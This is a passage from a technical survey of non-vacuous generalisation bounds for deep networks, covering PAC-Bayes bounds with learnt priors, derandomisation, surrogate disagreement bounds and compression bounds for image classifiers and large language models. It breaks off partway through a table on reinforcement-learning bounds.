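In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used the PAC-Bayes inequality to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks with between 6 and 43 times as many weights as training examples. Their bounds apply to networks with random noise added to the weights, not to the network that SGD produced. Later researchers have made such bounds much tighter, mostly by using training data to choose the prior, and have looked for ways to extend them to the network as trained.

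### Fitting the noise to the bound

The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9 in MNIST, using 55,000 training images. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the random starting weights w₀, then train the network with SGD in the ordinary way.
2. Add independent normal noise to every weight. The posterior Q has a centre w, which starts at the SGD weights, and a separate variance sᵢ for each weight. The prior P has its centre at w₀ and one variance λ for all weights.
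3. Adjust w, λ and every sᵢ by gradient descent to make the bound as small as possible, drawing fresh noise at each of 200,000 steps.
4. Freeze Q, draw 150,000 networks from it to estimate its average training error, and solve the sharper PAC-Bayes inequality for the true risk.

The error rate changes in jumps as the weights move, so step 3 uses a smooth loss instead. Step 3 also tunes λ, a parameter of the prior, to the data, but the prior must not depend on the data. Dziugaite and Roy therefore round λ to a value on a list fixed in advance and divide the permitted failure probability among the listed values.

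For these two normal distributions, the divergence is a sum over the weights:

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σ [ (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)²/λ + sᵢ/λ − 1 − ln(sᵢ/λ) ]

The first term grows with the distance a weight has moved. The other terms sum to zero when sᵢ = λ and grow as sᵢ shrinks, so they increase the divergence for every weight that has to be more precise than the prior. A weight that hardly affects the predictions can stay near its starting value, with as much noise as the prior gives it, and add almost nothing to the divergence. This is how a network with 471,000 weights can have a divergence of only 5,144.

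For that network, the noisy training error was 2.8%. Adding about 27 to the divergence for the confidence terms and dividing by n − 1 gives 0.094, and solving kl(0.028‖R) = 0.094 gives R = 16.1%. The square-root form would give 24.5%. The table shows all the bounds, each of which holds with probability 96.5%.

| Hidden layers × units | Weights | Test error, SGD network | Test error, randomised network | KL divergence | Bound |
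|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135.2% |

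The last figure is the square-root penalty alone, which is already above 100%. Fitting random labels required precise weights far from their starting values, and the divergence was about 39 times as large as on true labels. The bound therefore distinguishes random labels from true ones, which no bound based only on the architecture can do.

However, the bound tracks test error poorly as the network's size changes. With 600 units per layer, going from one hidden layer to three reduced the SGD network's test error from 1.8% to 1.3%, but the bound rose from 16.1% to 20.1%. Widening the two-layer network from 300 to 1,200 units per layer left the test error at 1.5% and raised the bound from 17.0% to 22.3%. Both increases are small next to the growth in the number of weights, which was sevenfold for the widened network, but test error did not rise in either case. The experiment used one learning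 rate and one optimiser for the initial training, so it does not show how the bound responds to changes in either.

Centring the prior on w₀ instead of zero made the bounds much smaller. Reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the weights but not the function, so every trained network has a huge number of equivalent copies. A prior centred on zero gives these copies equal probability, while Q is concentrated around one of them. With such a prior, averaging Q over every ordering of 600 units could lower the divergence by at most ln(600!), about 3,240, but Dziugaite and Roy found no tractable way to calculate the reduction. The random starting weights already favour one ordering, and SGD probably preserves most of it.

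### Training on the bound and learning the prior

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, skip the ordinary training of the posterior. They start Q at the prior and train it on a PAC-Bayes bound from the first step. One of their objectives comes from a form of the inequality that is tighter than the square root when the true risk is below 25%:

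R(Q) ≤ ( √(R̂(Q) + K/2) + √(K/2) )², where K = (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

With a training error of 1% and K = 0.001, this gives 1.6%, while the square-root form gives 3.2%.

They also learn the prior from data by splitting the training set, training an ordinary network on one part, and centring the prior on its weights. The posterior can depend on all the data, but the bound uses only the errors on the other part, and n is the size of that part. The bound remains valid because the prior is independent of the examples used to measure those errors.

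The table gives results for the objective above on the ordinary ten-class versions of both datasets. The last column is the test error of the network at the centre of the prior, before any training on the bound.

| Dataset and network | Data spent on the prior | Bound | Test error, randomised network | Test error, prior's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | none | 31.6% | 9.2% | 87.9% |
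| MNIST, fully connected | 50% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | none | 21.7% | 5.1% | 94.8% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 50% | 30.3% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 50% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 16.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 70% | 18.1% | 14.6% | 14.9% |

Training a network to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound increases its error when the prior doesn't depend on data. On MNIST, the fully connected network had 9.2% error when trained this way, compared with 1.5% under ordinary training, because the bound's divergence term keeps the weights close to their random initial values. Using half the data to construct the prior removes most of this increase in error and brings the bound within a percentage point of the test error.

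### How much of the tightness is a held-out test?

The last two columns of the table are nearly equal whenever the prior was trained on some of the data. The posterior barely moved from the prior, and almost all the learning happened while training the prior. The remaining examples then work much like a test set.

We can estimate what the PAC-Bayes step added by comparing its bounds with a test-set bound for the prior network, based on that network's errors on the examples not used to train it. If its error rate on those examples matched its test error, the test-set bound at the same confidence, in its sharper kl form, would be about 1.2% for the convolutional network on MNIST and 15.7% for the 15-layer network with 70% of CIFAR-10 used to train its prior. The PAC-Bayes bounds were 1.6% and 18.1%. Another training objective reached 16.7% on CIFAR-10, but only by keeping the posterior even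 closer to the prior. On this estimate, the data used to train the prior account for all of the tightness, and the PAC-Bayes step makes the guarantee slightly looser.

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, also conclude that on CIFAR-10 the method becomes equivalent to a train-test split with extra machinery. Their claim that it brings no gain in performance is slightly too strong, because with half the data used for the prior, one objective lowered the 9-layer network's error from 25.2% to 23.1%. However, its bound was 37.3%, compared with 29.0% for the objective that moved the posterior least from the prior. The posterior can improve on the prior, but the bound's penalty for moving it outweighs the improvement.

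The same issue affects the evidence that the bound tracks test error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 convolutional networks on a tenth of MNIST, varying the prior's noise, the dropout rate, and the learning rates and momentum used for the prior and the posterior. The bound rose and fell with test error, clearly enough that they used it to choose hyperparameters in their other experiments. A bound that is close to an error count on held-out examples should track test error, as validation error would. The result shows that learnt-prior bounds are useful for choosing models, but it is much weaker evidence that the divergence term measures something that generalisation depends on.

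### Bounds without data in the prior since 2020

García-Pérez and colleagues therefore work only with priors that have seen no data, and try to get more out of the inequality itself. The tightest limit q on the true risk solves kl(p‖q) = K, where p is the training error. It has no simple formula, so earlier researchers trained on looser limits that do. Differentiating the equation gives the exact effect of a small change in K,

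∂q/∂K = 1 / ( (1 − p)/(1 − q) − p/q )

and a similar expression for p, so an optimiser can follow the gradient of the tightest limit directly. A second change deals with the smooth loss used in training. Minimising a bound on that loss does not minimise the bound on the error rate, because the balance between fitting the data and staying near the prior differs. They found that the two losses were nearly proportional during training, and used the ratio to restore the balance.

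On MNIST, with the same fully connected architecture as in the table, García-Pérez and colleagues obtained a best bound of 31.5%, almost the same as the 31.6% from 2020. After they tuned the weight given to the divergence, three different objectives gave this value. The choice of inequality is therefore unlikely to be limiting the bound for this network now.

The changes did matter on CIFAR-10. A four-layer network with 9,946 weights got a bound of 73.8%, against 84.1% with the older objective, and one with 315,722 weights got 75.8%. For a five-layer network, only the exact gradient gave a non-vacuous bound, 75.6%, while the other two objectives left the posterior at the prior. All three objectives gave vacuous bounds for larger networks. Even the network with the 73.8% bound classified poorly, with about 59% training error.

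They attribute the problem to the divergence growing with the number of weights, although far fewer directions matter to the function. They think PAC-Bayes in its present state is very unlikely to explain why deep learning works so well. The experiments support this view for independent normal noise on individual weights. Part of the criticism does not apply to other priors, such as those that favour networks with short descriptions.

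### From the randomised network to the deployed one

The guarantees above cover an average over Q, but people normally deploy a single network. If the average true risk is at most 16.1%, no more than half of the networks drawn from Q can have a true risk above 32.2%. The bound does not limit the risk of the network at the centre of Q, which has probability zero under Q and so does not affect the average. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the SGD network performed better than the randomised one, but the bound did not cover it.

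Removing the randomness would be easy if the loss were convex in the weights, because the loss at the centre could then never exceed the average loss around it. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights, so researchers need another way to relate the loss at the centre to the loss around it.

One link uses margins, the differences between the score of the correct class and the highest wrong score. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, describe how Neyshabur and colleagues used it in 2018. Suppose the noise changes every score by less than γ/4, on every possible input. A margin then changes by less than γ/2, which gives a chain of three inequalities:

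- The centre's true error is at most the average rate at which noisy networks have margins below γ/2 on new data.
- By PAC-Bayes, that rate is at most the same rate on the training data plus the penalty.
- The rate on the training data is at most the rate at which the centre itself has margins below γ.

The noise has to be harmless on every possible input, so it must be very small, which makes the divergence large. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience*, relaxed this requirement. They check that the network tolerates noise on the training data, then prove that the conditions behind this tolerance also hold on most new data. Their bound covers the original network. It avoids the product of the layers' spectral norms that appears in the 2018 bound, but it requires the inputs to the network's non-linear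 steps to be not too close to zero on the training examples.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues replace margins with an exact identity. Define the Jensen gap J as the loss at the centre minus the average loss over Q. It has one value on the training data, J_train, and another on new data, J_new. Applying PAC-Bayes to the average loss gives

true loss at the centre ≤ training loss at the centre + PAC-Bayes penalty + (J_new − J_train)

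The last term is all that removing the randomness adds to the bound. For smooth losses and smooth networks, they bound this term using the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. All their extra terms vanish as the training set grows, whereas an earlier margin-based approach leaves a remainder that does not shrink.

They compared the result with a margin bound by Biggs and Guedj (2022) on MNIST, using networks with one hidden layer trained with Adam. To describe the effect of width, they fitted a curve of the form width^a to each quantity. The table gives the exponent a.

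| Quantity | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Biggs and Guedj's margin bound | 0.759 | 0.457 |
| Smoothness-based bound | 0.274 | 0.378 |
| Test error | −0.045 | −0.107 |

At the lower learning rate, making the network ten times wider multiplies the margin bound by 5.7, the new smoothness-based bound by 1.9 and the test error by 0.9. At the higher rate, the factors are 2.9, 2.4 and 0.8. Both bounds therefore rise with width while the test error falls. The smoothness-based bound rises more slowly than the margin bound at both rates, but the difference is much smaller at the higher rate.

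The smoothness-based bound also appears fragile to changes in batch size. It rose with batch size at the lower learning rate (exponent 0.078) and fell at the higher one (exponent −0.152), while test error hardly depended on batch size at either rate (exponents −0.026 and −0.024).

None of these values is a guarantee. Both bounds were 1 with the real number of training examples, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues used a hypothetical sample size of 10¹¹ to compare widths. They also replaced worst cases over all permitted weights with the largest values seen during training, which understates the bounds. This approach currently gives vacuous bounds for the network as trained, and they do not track width.

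### Certifying a surrogate and counting disagreements

Bazinet and colleagues bound the risk of a target network f without using its weights. They find a surrogate network h that already has a good bound, and measure how often f and h give different answers. If f is wrong on an input, then either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so the true risk of f is at most the true risk of h plus the probability of disagreement.

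Counting disagreements requires no labels. For m new unlabelled inputs on which f and h disagree k times, the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(f) ≤ R(h) + B(k, m, δ)

where B(k, m, δ) is the largest disagreement rate at which k or fewer disagreements in m trials would still have probability at least δ. Both networks must be fixed before anyone looks at the m inputs.

Suppose the surrogate has a bound of 3%, and the two networks disagree on 100 of 10,000 unlabelled images. For δ = 0.01, B is about 1.26%, so the target's true risk is at most about 4.3%. If the surrogate's bound also has a 1% chance of failing, the combined guarantee holds with probability at least 98%.

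In the experiments, the targets were a small convolutional network (CNN) on MNIST and a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The table gives bounds on the target for different surrogates.

| Surrogate | CNN on MNIST | ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed network | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn (charges for the number of training examples it selects) | 3.9% | 57.1% |
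| Randomised PAC-Bayes network | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Best network trained on a deliberately chosen subset | 21.5% | 81.7% |
| *Target's actual test error* | *0.5%* | *5.8%* |

All these bounds are non-vacuous and cover the unmodified target. For comparison, a norm-based bound for the same ResNet18 was about 4 × 10²¹ per cent.

The tightest results again come from held-out labels. When a surrogate is trained on a random subset of the labelled examples, the rest can serve as a test set for the surrogate, but not for the target, which was trained on them. If the 9,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images had been labelled, a direct test-set bound on the ResNet18 would have been about 6.6%. The method is therefore most useful when labelling fresh data is expensive but collecting it is not.

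The inequality is also always loose when the target is more accurate than the surrogate. The compressed surrogate for CIFAR-10 had 15.0% test error and the ResNet18 had 5.8%, so they must disagree on at least 9.1% of images, mostly images that the ResNet18 classifies correctly. The theorem adds these disagreements to the bound as if they were errors. Even with unlimited data, this surrogate could not give a bound below about 24%. Improving the ResNet18 while keeping the same surrogate could increase disagreement and raise the bound even as the true error fell.

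Bazinet and colleagues used the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2 to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Each surrogate was a small adjustment, of about 2 kilobytes, to a pretrained model, and was trained to imitate its target on the unlabelled reviews. Because the surrogate depends on those reviews, the guarantee must hold for all possible surrogates at once, and the length of the surrogate's description counts twice in the bound.

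Bazinet and colleagues measured risk with the Huber loss, a smooth loss that cannot exceed 0.18 in this set-up. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059, and GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a bound of 0.152. The researchers call both bounds non-vacuous because they are below the maximum. But the maximum of 0.18 suggests that the loss depends on one minus the probability given to the correct label. If so, a model that always gave each label a probability of 50% would score 0.08, and only the DistilBERT bound meets the stricter standard of beating that score. Their bounds on the error rate are below the 50% expected from guessing for both models.

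The theorem can also bound the difference in true error between two networks when neither has a useful bound of its own. For some 4-bit versions of DistilBERT and GPT-2, the bound on the difference from the full-precision model was about two percentage points.

### What the surrogate explains

A disagreement bound depends on the target network only through its predictions, so it is valid for any optimiser, learning rate, width or depth. For the same reason, like a test-set bound, it does not connect the target's low error to anything about its training. Networks trained with SGD and Adam would get the same bound if they disagreed with the surrogate equally often.

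The surrogate could still supply part of an explanation. If a network with a short description agrees with the target on most inputs, the target computes something close to a simple function, however complicated its weights are. An explanation should arguably be based on the function a network computes rather than on its weights.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, though, the surrogates are simple mostly because their complexity is measured relative to a pretrained network. The compressed surrogate began as a ResNet18 pretrained on half the training data, and the bound counts only a later adjustment of about 30 bytes, which improved the network marginally or not at all. The PAC-Bayes surrogate was pretrained on 60% or 70% of the data and then changed so little that its divergence was 1.6. Both certificates are therefore close to test-set bounds on a pretrained network, and they do not explain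 why that network generalises.

### Two verdicts on a bound for unmodified ImageNet networks

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report bounds for 30 ImageNet classifiers exactly as trained, with up to 645 million weights. Bazinet and colleagues describe the same kind of bound as vacuous. The method divides the space of inputs into regions, 200 in the main experiments, and counts the training examples in each. The bound is then

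true risk ≤ training error + a term that depends on the counts, the sample size and the confidence level

Part of the conflict comes from the datasets. On ImageNet, where guessing gives 99.9% error, the 30 bounds ranged from 40.1% to 55.9% with randomly placed regions. Bazinet and colleagues applied the formula to the far smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets and got bounds of 86.6% and 90.6%. Guessing gives 90% error on both, so the CIFAR-10 bound is vacuous and the MNIST bound nearly so. Than and Phan state that their bound is vacuous when data are scarce.

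The more serious problem is that the added term does not depend on the network. With randomly placed regions, it is 36.65 percentage points for all 30 classifiers, so the bound ranks them only by training error. The lowest bound, 40.1%, is for a vision transformer with 20.3% test error, while the network with the lowest test error, 11.8%, has a bound of 42.2%. Than and Phan report another quantity that correlates at 0.986 with test error across six models, but they compute it from errors on the ImageNet validation images, which are also the source of the test errors.

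A constant term also conflicts with the random-label experiment. The ImageNet network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues fitted to random labels had 4.8% training error and 99.9% test error. The region counts depend only on the images, so the formula would give this network a bound of about 41%. It would give a lookup table of the training set an even smaller bound, 36.65%, although the table would be wrong on almost every new image.

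The theorem explicitly allows the model to depend on the training data, so it cannot be correct as stated. The error appears to be in a proof step that replaces the trained model with a fixed one and then averages over the possible fixed models. As with Hoeffding's inequality, this step is valid only for a model chosen without using the data, and for such a model a simple error count gives a much tighter bound.

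## Compression bounds, from image classifiers to language models

The bit-counting bound requires a network with a short description, which ordinary training does not produce. Researchers have therefore changed the training so that the finished network is guaranteed to have a short description. This has produced non-vacuous bounds for ImageNet classifiers and for language models with billions of weights. Much of the disagreement about the value of these bounds arises because they cover only the compressed networks.

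### Training in a small subspace

In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) use a four-step method for a network with D weights.

1. Generate random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P from a fixed seed. P has D rows and d columns, where d is far smaller than D.
2. Train only a list w of d numbers, and set the network's weights to θ₀ + Pw.
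3. Quantise w, which means replacing each number with the nearest of L permitted levels. Continue training for a while so that both the numbers and the levels adjust.
4. Encode the result with arithmetic coding, which spends fewer bits on the levels that occur more often.

The network can still have millions of weights, but they all depend on d numbers. Anyone with the seed can regenerate θ₀ and P, so the description only has to contain w. Its length is at most about

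d × H + L × (16 + log₂ d) + 2 bits

where H is the average number of bits per entry of w. The middle term pays for writing down the levels and their frequencies.

The best CIFAR-10 network used d = 3,500 and L = 7. Seven levels need at most log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits per number, so the 3,500 numbers take at most 9,826 bits. The rest of the description takes about 200 bits, which brings the total to about 1.2 kilobytes. An analyst can also try several combinations of d, L and other hyperparameters and keep the best, as long as the description includes the choice. Choosing one of eight combinations adds three bits to the description.

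Training within the subspace works far better than shrinking a finished network. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced the subspace with pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, the CIFAR-10 description grew from 1.2 to 57.8 kilobytes and the bound rose to 100%.

### Bounds for image classifiers

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018). They pruned and quantised a network, counted its bits, and used the network's tolerance of noise to reduce the count. Their ImageNet network took up 358 kilobytes and had an error bound of 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for guessing. The bound was 46% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

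The table shows the bounds that subspace training achieved four years later. All are for networks trained from random weights and hold with 95% confidence. The last column estimates the compressed network's training error by applying the sharper PAC-Bayes inequality to the description length and bound in the two columns before it.

| Dataset | Error from guessing | Description | Bound | Implied training error |
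|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 4% |
| FashionMNIST | 90% | 0.8 KB | 32.8% | 16% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90% | 1.3 KB | 36.1% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 63% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | 73% |

All six bounds are non-vacuous, and they roughly follow the difficulty of the data. But the compressed networks are poor classifiers on the harder datasets. An ordinary network can fit all the CIFAR-10 training images, while the compressed one gets about a third of them wrong.

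Lotfi and colleagues also tried priors trained on part of the data. The bounds fell to 1.4% on MNIST, 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet. But the best value of d was zero, so these bounds were in effect held-out tests, like the learnt-prior bounds of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. Lotfi and colleagues therefore rely on data-independent priors to explain generalisation. Transfer-learning bounds lie between the data-independent and data-dependent kinds. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1%, but this bound covers only the fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

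### Data structure, symmetry and model size

If networks generalise because they have short descriptions, the bound should change when the data lose their structure. Lotfi and colleagues tested this with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and a fully connected network. Each had 500,000 weights.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network had a lower bound than the fully connected one, which matches the better generalisation of convolutional networks on images. Lotfi and colleagues then shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that the convolutional filters rely on. The convolutional network became much less compressible, and its bound was worse than the fully connected network's. When they shuffled the labels instead, the bound was 100% for both networks at every value of d.

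They ran a similar test on equivariance, meaning that a network's internal responses transform predictably when its input does. They compared a network equivariant to rotations in steps of 45 degrees with an ordinary one of almost exactly the same size, about 1.45 million weights. The equivariant network had the lower bound on rotated digits, but this advantage disappeared on upright digits, and the number of weights could not have predicted either result.

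The bound did less well on model size. Lotfi and colleagues varied the width of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from about 10,000 to 10 million weights. Larger networks compressed by a larger factor, but their total compressed size still grew slowly. The bound was therefore lowest for a network with slightly more weights than training examples, and it rose by a few percentage points for larger networks, which tend to generalise better. At a fixed d of 35,000, the bound reproduced "double descent", in which test error rises and then falls as width increases, but its values were about 85% to 90%.

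### Changing the optimiser

Some researchers think that the noise in SGD steers networks towards solutions that generalise. To test this, Lotfi and colleagues compared small-batch training with full-batch gradient descent, which lacks this noise, and computed a bound for each. They also varied the weight decay in the full-batch runs. They call the small-batch runs SGD, although their training details list Adam with a learning rate of 0.001.

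| Dataset and network | Small batches | Full dataset, range over weight decays |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 11.6% | 11.2–12.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 74.7% | 75.3–77.8% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 58.2% | 61.4–65.8% |

They conclude that the biases of SGD may help but are not needed to explain why networks generalise well. The similar bounds for the first two networks support this. For the small convolutional network, removing the noise raised the bound by at least 3 percentage points, and changing only the weight decay shifted it by more than 4. Repeating the calculation ten times changed the bounds by only about half a percentage point, so these differences are probably real.

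The experiment is one of the few direct tests of how a non-vacuous bound changes with the optimiser. The change is small compared with the changes of many orders of magnitude in some norm-based measures. However, Lotfi and colleagues don't report test errors for these bounds, so we can't tell whether the differences track generalisation. The two kinds of run also differed in learning rate, schedule and length of training.

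A larger problem appears in the two CIFAR-10 rows, where changing the architecture from the small network to ResNet-18 raised the bound by 16 points. Yet ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way had a test error of only 5.8% in the experiments of Bazinet and colleagues.

### Language models, with documents as data points

Lotfi and colleagues extended the method to language models in 2023. They had to count each document, rather than each token, as an example because the tokens in a document depend on one another. This left them with few examples for very large models.

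They responded with a stronger form of compression called SubLoRA. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix fixed and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, the thin matrices contain 8,000 numbers instead of a million. SubLoRA then generates those numbers from an even shorter list w, as in subspace training. Both parts were necessary, because LoRA alone gave vacuous bounds on next-token prediction error and the subspace alone left the training loss high.

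Lotfi and colleagues used SubLoRA to obtain non-vacuous bounds for GPT-2 models with up to about 800 million weights. Larger models had better bounds, whereas larger image classifiers had worse ones. The 2022 paper had suggested that a non-linear compression scheme might reverse the image-classifier result, and SubLoRA is non-linear because it multiplies two learned matrices. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the improvement disproves the claim that larger models are just better at repeating their training data. Their argument holds for the compressed models, but those models wrote ungrammatical text, so they are weak evidence about the models people use.

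### Language models, with tokens as data points

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens instead of documents. Their proof uses Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that allows each outcome to depend on the earlier ones. For m tokens, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average expected loss on the next token, given each training context ≤ training loss + Δ × √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

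Here Δ is the range of the smoothed loss, averaged over the tokens as a root mean square, and P(h) is the prior probability of the model.

The penalty is much smaller when the bound counts tokens rather than documents. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights at 2 bits each, a vocabulary of 32,000 and 1.2 trillion training tokens, and its predictions are smoothed with 10% uniform guessing. The range Δ is about 18 bits and the penalty is about 3.7 bits per token, well below the 15 bits per token of uniform guessing. If the same text were counted as 1.2 billion documents of 1,000 tokens, the penalty would be 115 bits.

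This allowed much milder compression. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2 models with up to 70 billion weights, using public versions that other researchers had quantised to 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight after normal training. These models write good text. Within a model family, bounds were usually tighter for models with smaller compressed sizes, although some larger models had tighter bounds than smaller ones of a different architecture. The chat versions of LLaMA2 had looser bounds than the originals.

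The guarantee covers only new next tokens, averaged over the contexts in the training data. If a training document begins "The committee met on", the bound covers other words that might have followed that opening, but not a document with a different opening. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens could follow a typical context, so a model cannot do well by memorising the one that did. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes, by drawing new next tokens from LLaMA2-7B. The estimates had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. This is modest support, since larger GPT-2 models are better at nearly everything, and almost any measure of quality would correlate with size.

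### How the bound changes with scale

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, bound the same quantity and ask how it changes as models grow. They consider models trained "compute-optimally", which means that the number of weights N and the number of tokens D give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. The ratio N/D is then about 1/20 at every size. Their bound, in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), is

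expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

where V is the vocabulary size and C is approximately (N/D) × b × ln 2 for a model stored at b bits per weight. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token around the value that the model itself expects. The quantisation gap is the training loss added by rounding the weights.

The main improvement is in the first penalty term, which is proportional to C instead of √C. When C is 0.1, √C is 0.32, about three times as large.

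Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound at 4 bits per weight, which gives C = 0.14. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and intermediate checkpoints. The table gives the approximate size of each term for a vocabulary of 50,000, using their fitted formula for the variation, Σ = 0.27 + 8,337 × N^(−0.54).

| Term | 400 million weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
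| C ln V | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Smoothing, √(2C) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Loss variation, Σ√C | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Quantisation gap | a fraction of a nat | smaller |

The bound improves with scale and is far below the 10.8 nats of guessing. But the two largest terms do not change, and the loss variation falls by only about 0.05 nats, so most of the improvement must come from the training loss, which also falls as models grow. The result also depends on the training data growing in proportion to the model, so it does not show what happens when a larger model is trained on the same amount of data. The largest model, with 12 billion weights, did not quantise properly, and Finzi and colleagues left it out.

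They give a separate argument that C itself should fall with scale. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first piece of text using the model's predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both train on it in the same way. They repeat this until the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The sender never transmits any weights, and the length of the whole message is the total training loss. Subtracting the length of the same text encoded with the final model leaves an estimate of the information in the model, which is the area between the training curve and its final value.

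For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly as √N while the number of tokens grew in proportion to N, so the information per token fell. The resulting bounds were worse than those from 4-bit weights at every size tested, but Finzi and colleagues expect them to become better at around 20 or 30 billion weights. This version is not strictly a guarantee, because the subtraction relies on an estimate instead of a proved limit. The bound would also change with the optimiser. If two learning rates led to the same final loss, the run that reached it sooner would have a smaller area and a lower bound.

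### A bound for reinforcement learning

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies bit counting to the later training that teaches language models to solve problems. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and the optimiser makes rewarded answers more likely. The bound is a lower limit on accuracy, so the penalty is subtracted.

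The model samples its tokens at random, so its score varies even on a fixed prompt, and the token probabilities depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick to separate the randomness from the model. They add independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to the model's logit for every possible token, then pick the token with the highest total. This gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but the answer is now a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, and the noise distribution is the same for every model.

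Suppose there are m training prompts, n sampled answers per prompt, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model in the code at once,

true accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

where C is now the length in bits of the change to the pretrained model. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality twice, once to the draw of the prompts and once to the noise. The split makes the penalty slightly larger than necessary. A model's average score on one prompt is a number between 0 and 1 whose expected value is the true accuracy, so applying the inequality once to the m prompts would remove the 1/√n.

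The penalty depends heavily on C. With 450,000 prompts, 64 answers each and δ = 0.05:

- For C = 1,000, the numerator is 693 + 14 + 4 = 711. Dividing by 900,000 and taking the square root gives 0.028, and multiplying by 1.125 gives a penalty of 3.2 percentage points.
- For C = 1,000,000, the numerator is about 693,000, the square root is 0.88 and the penalty is 98.7 points. A model that solved every training problem would have a guaranteed accuracy of only 1.3%.

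### Teacher, student and five levels

Zhu and colleagues train in stages to get a short description without losing much accuracy. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion weights.

1. They train a teacher by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA of rank 64.
2. They train a student by on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's.
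3. The student can change only through TinyLoRA, which adjusts each weight matrix using 16 trainable numbers and fixed matrices derived from the pretrained weights and a random seed. With 249 adjusted matrices, there are 3,984 trainable numbers.
4. They quantise those numbers to five levels and encode them.

The theorem's complexity penalty depends only on the final student, so the teacher can be as large as necessary without loosening the bound. Distillation helps because it provides a signal at every token, while reinforcement learning gives one reward per answer. Without distillation, the bounds were 15% worse on average.

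They tested four domains. The table gives the description lengths they report and the penalties that follow from the theorem. The last column includes 2.2 points for estimating training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 prompts.

| Domain | Training prompts | Description (bits) | Penalty from the description | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 points | 10.9 points |
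| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 points | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 points | 8.3 points |
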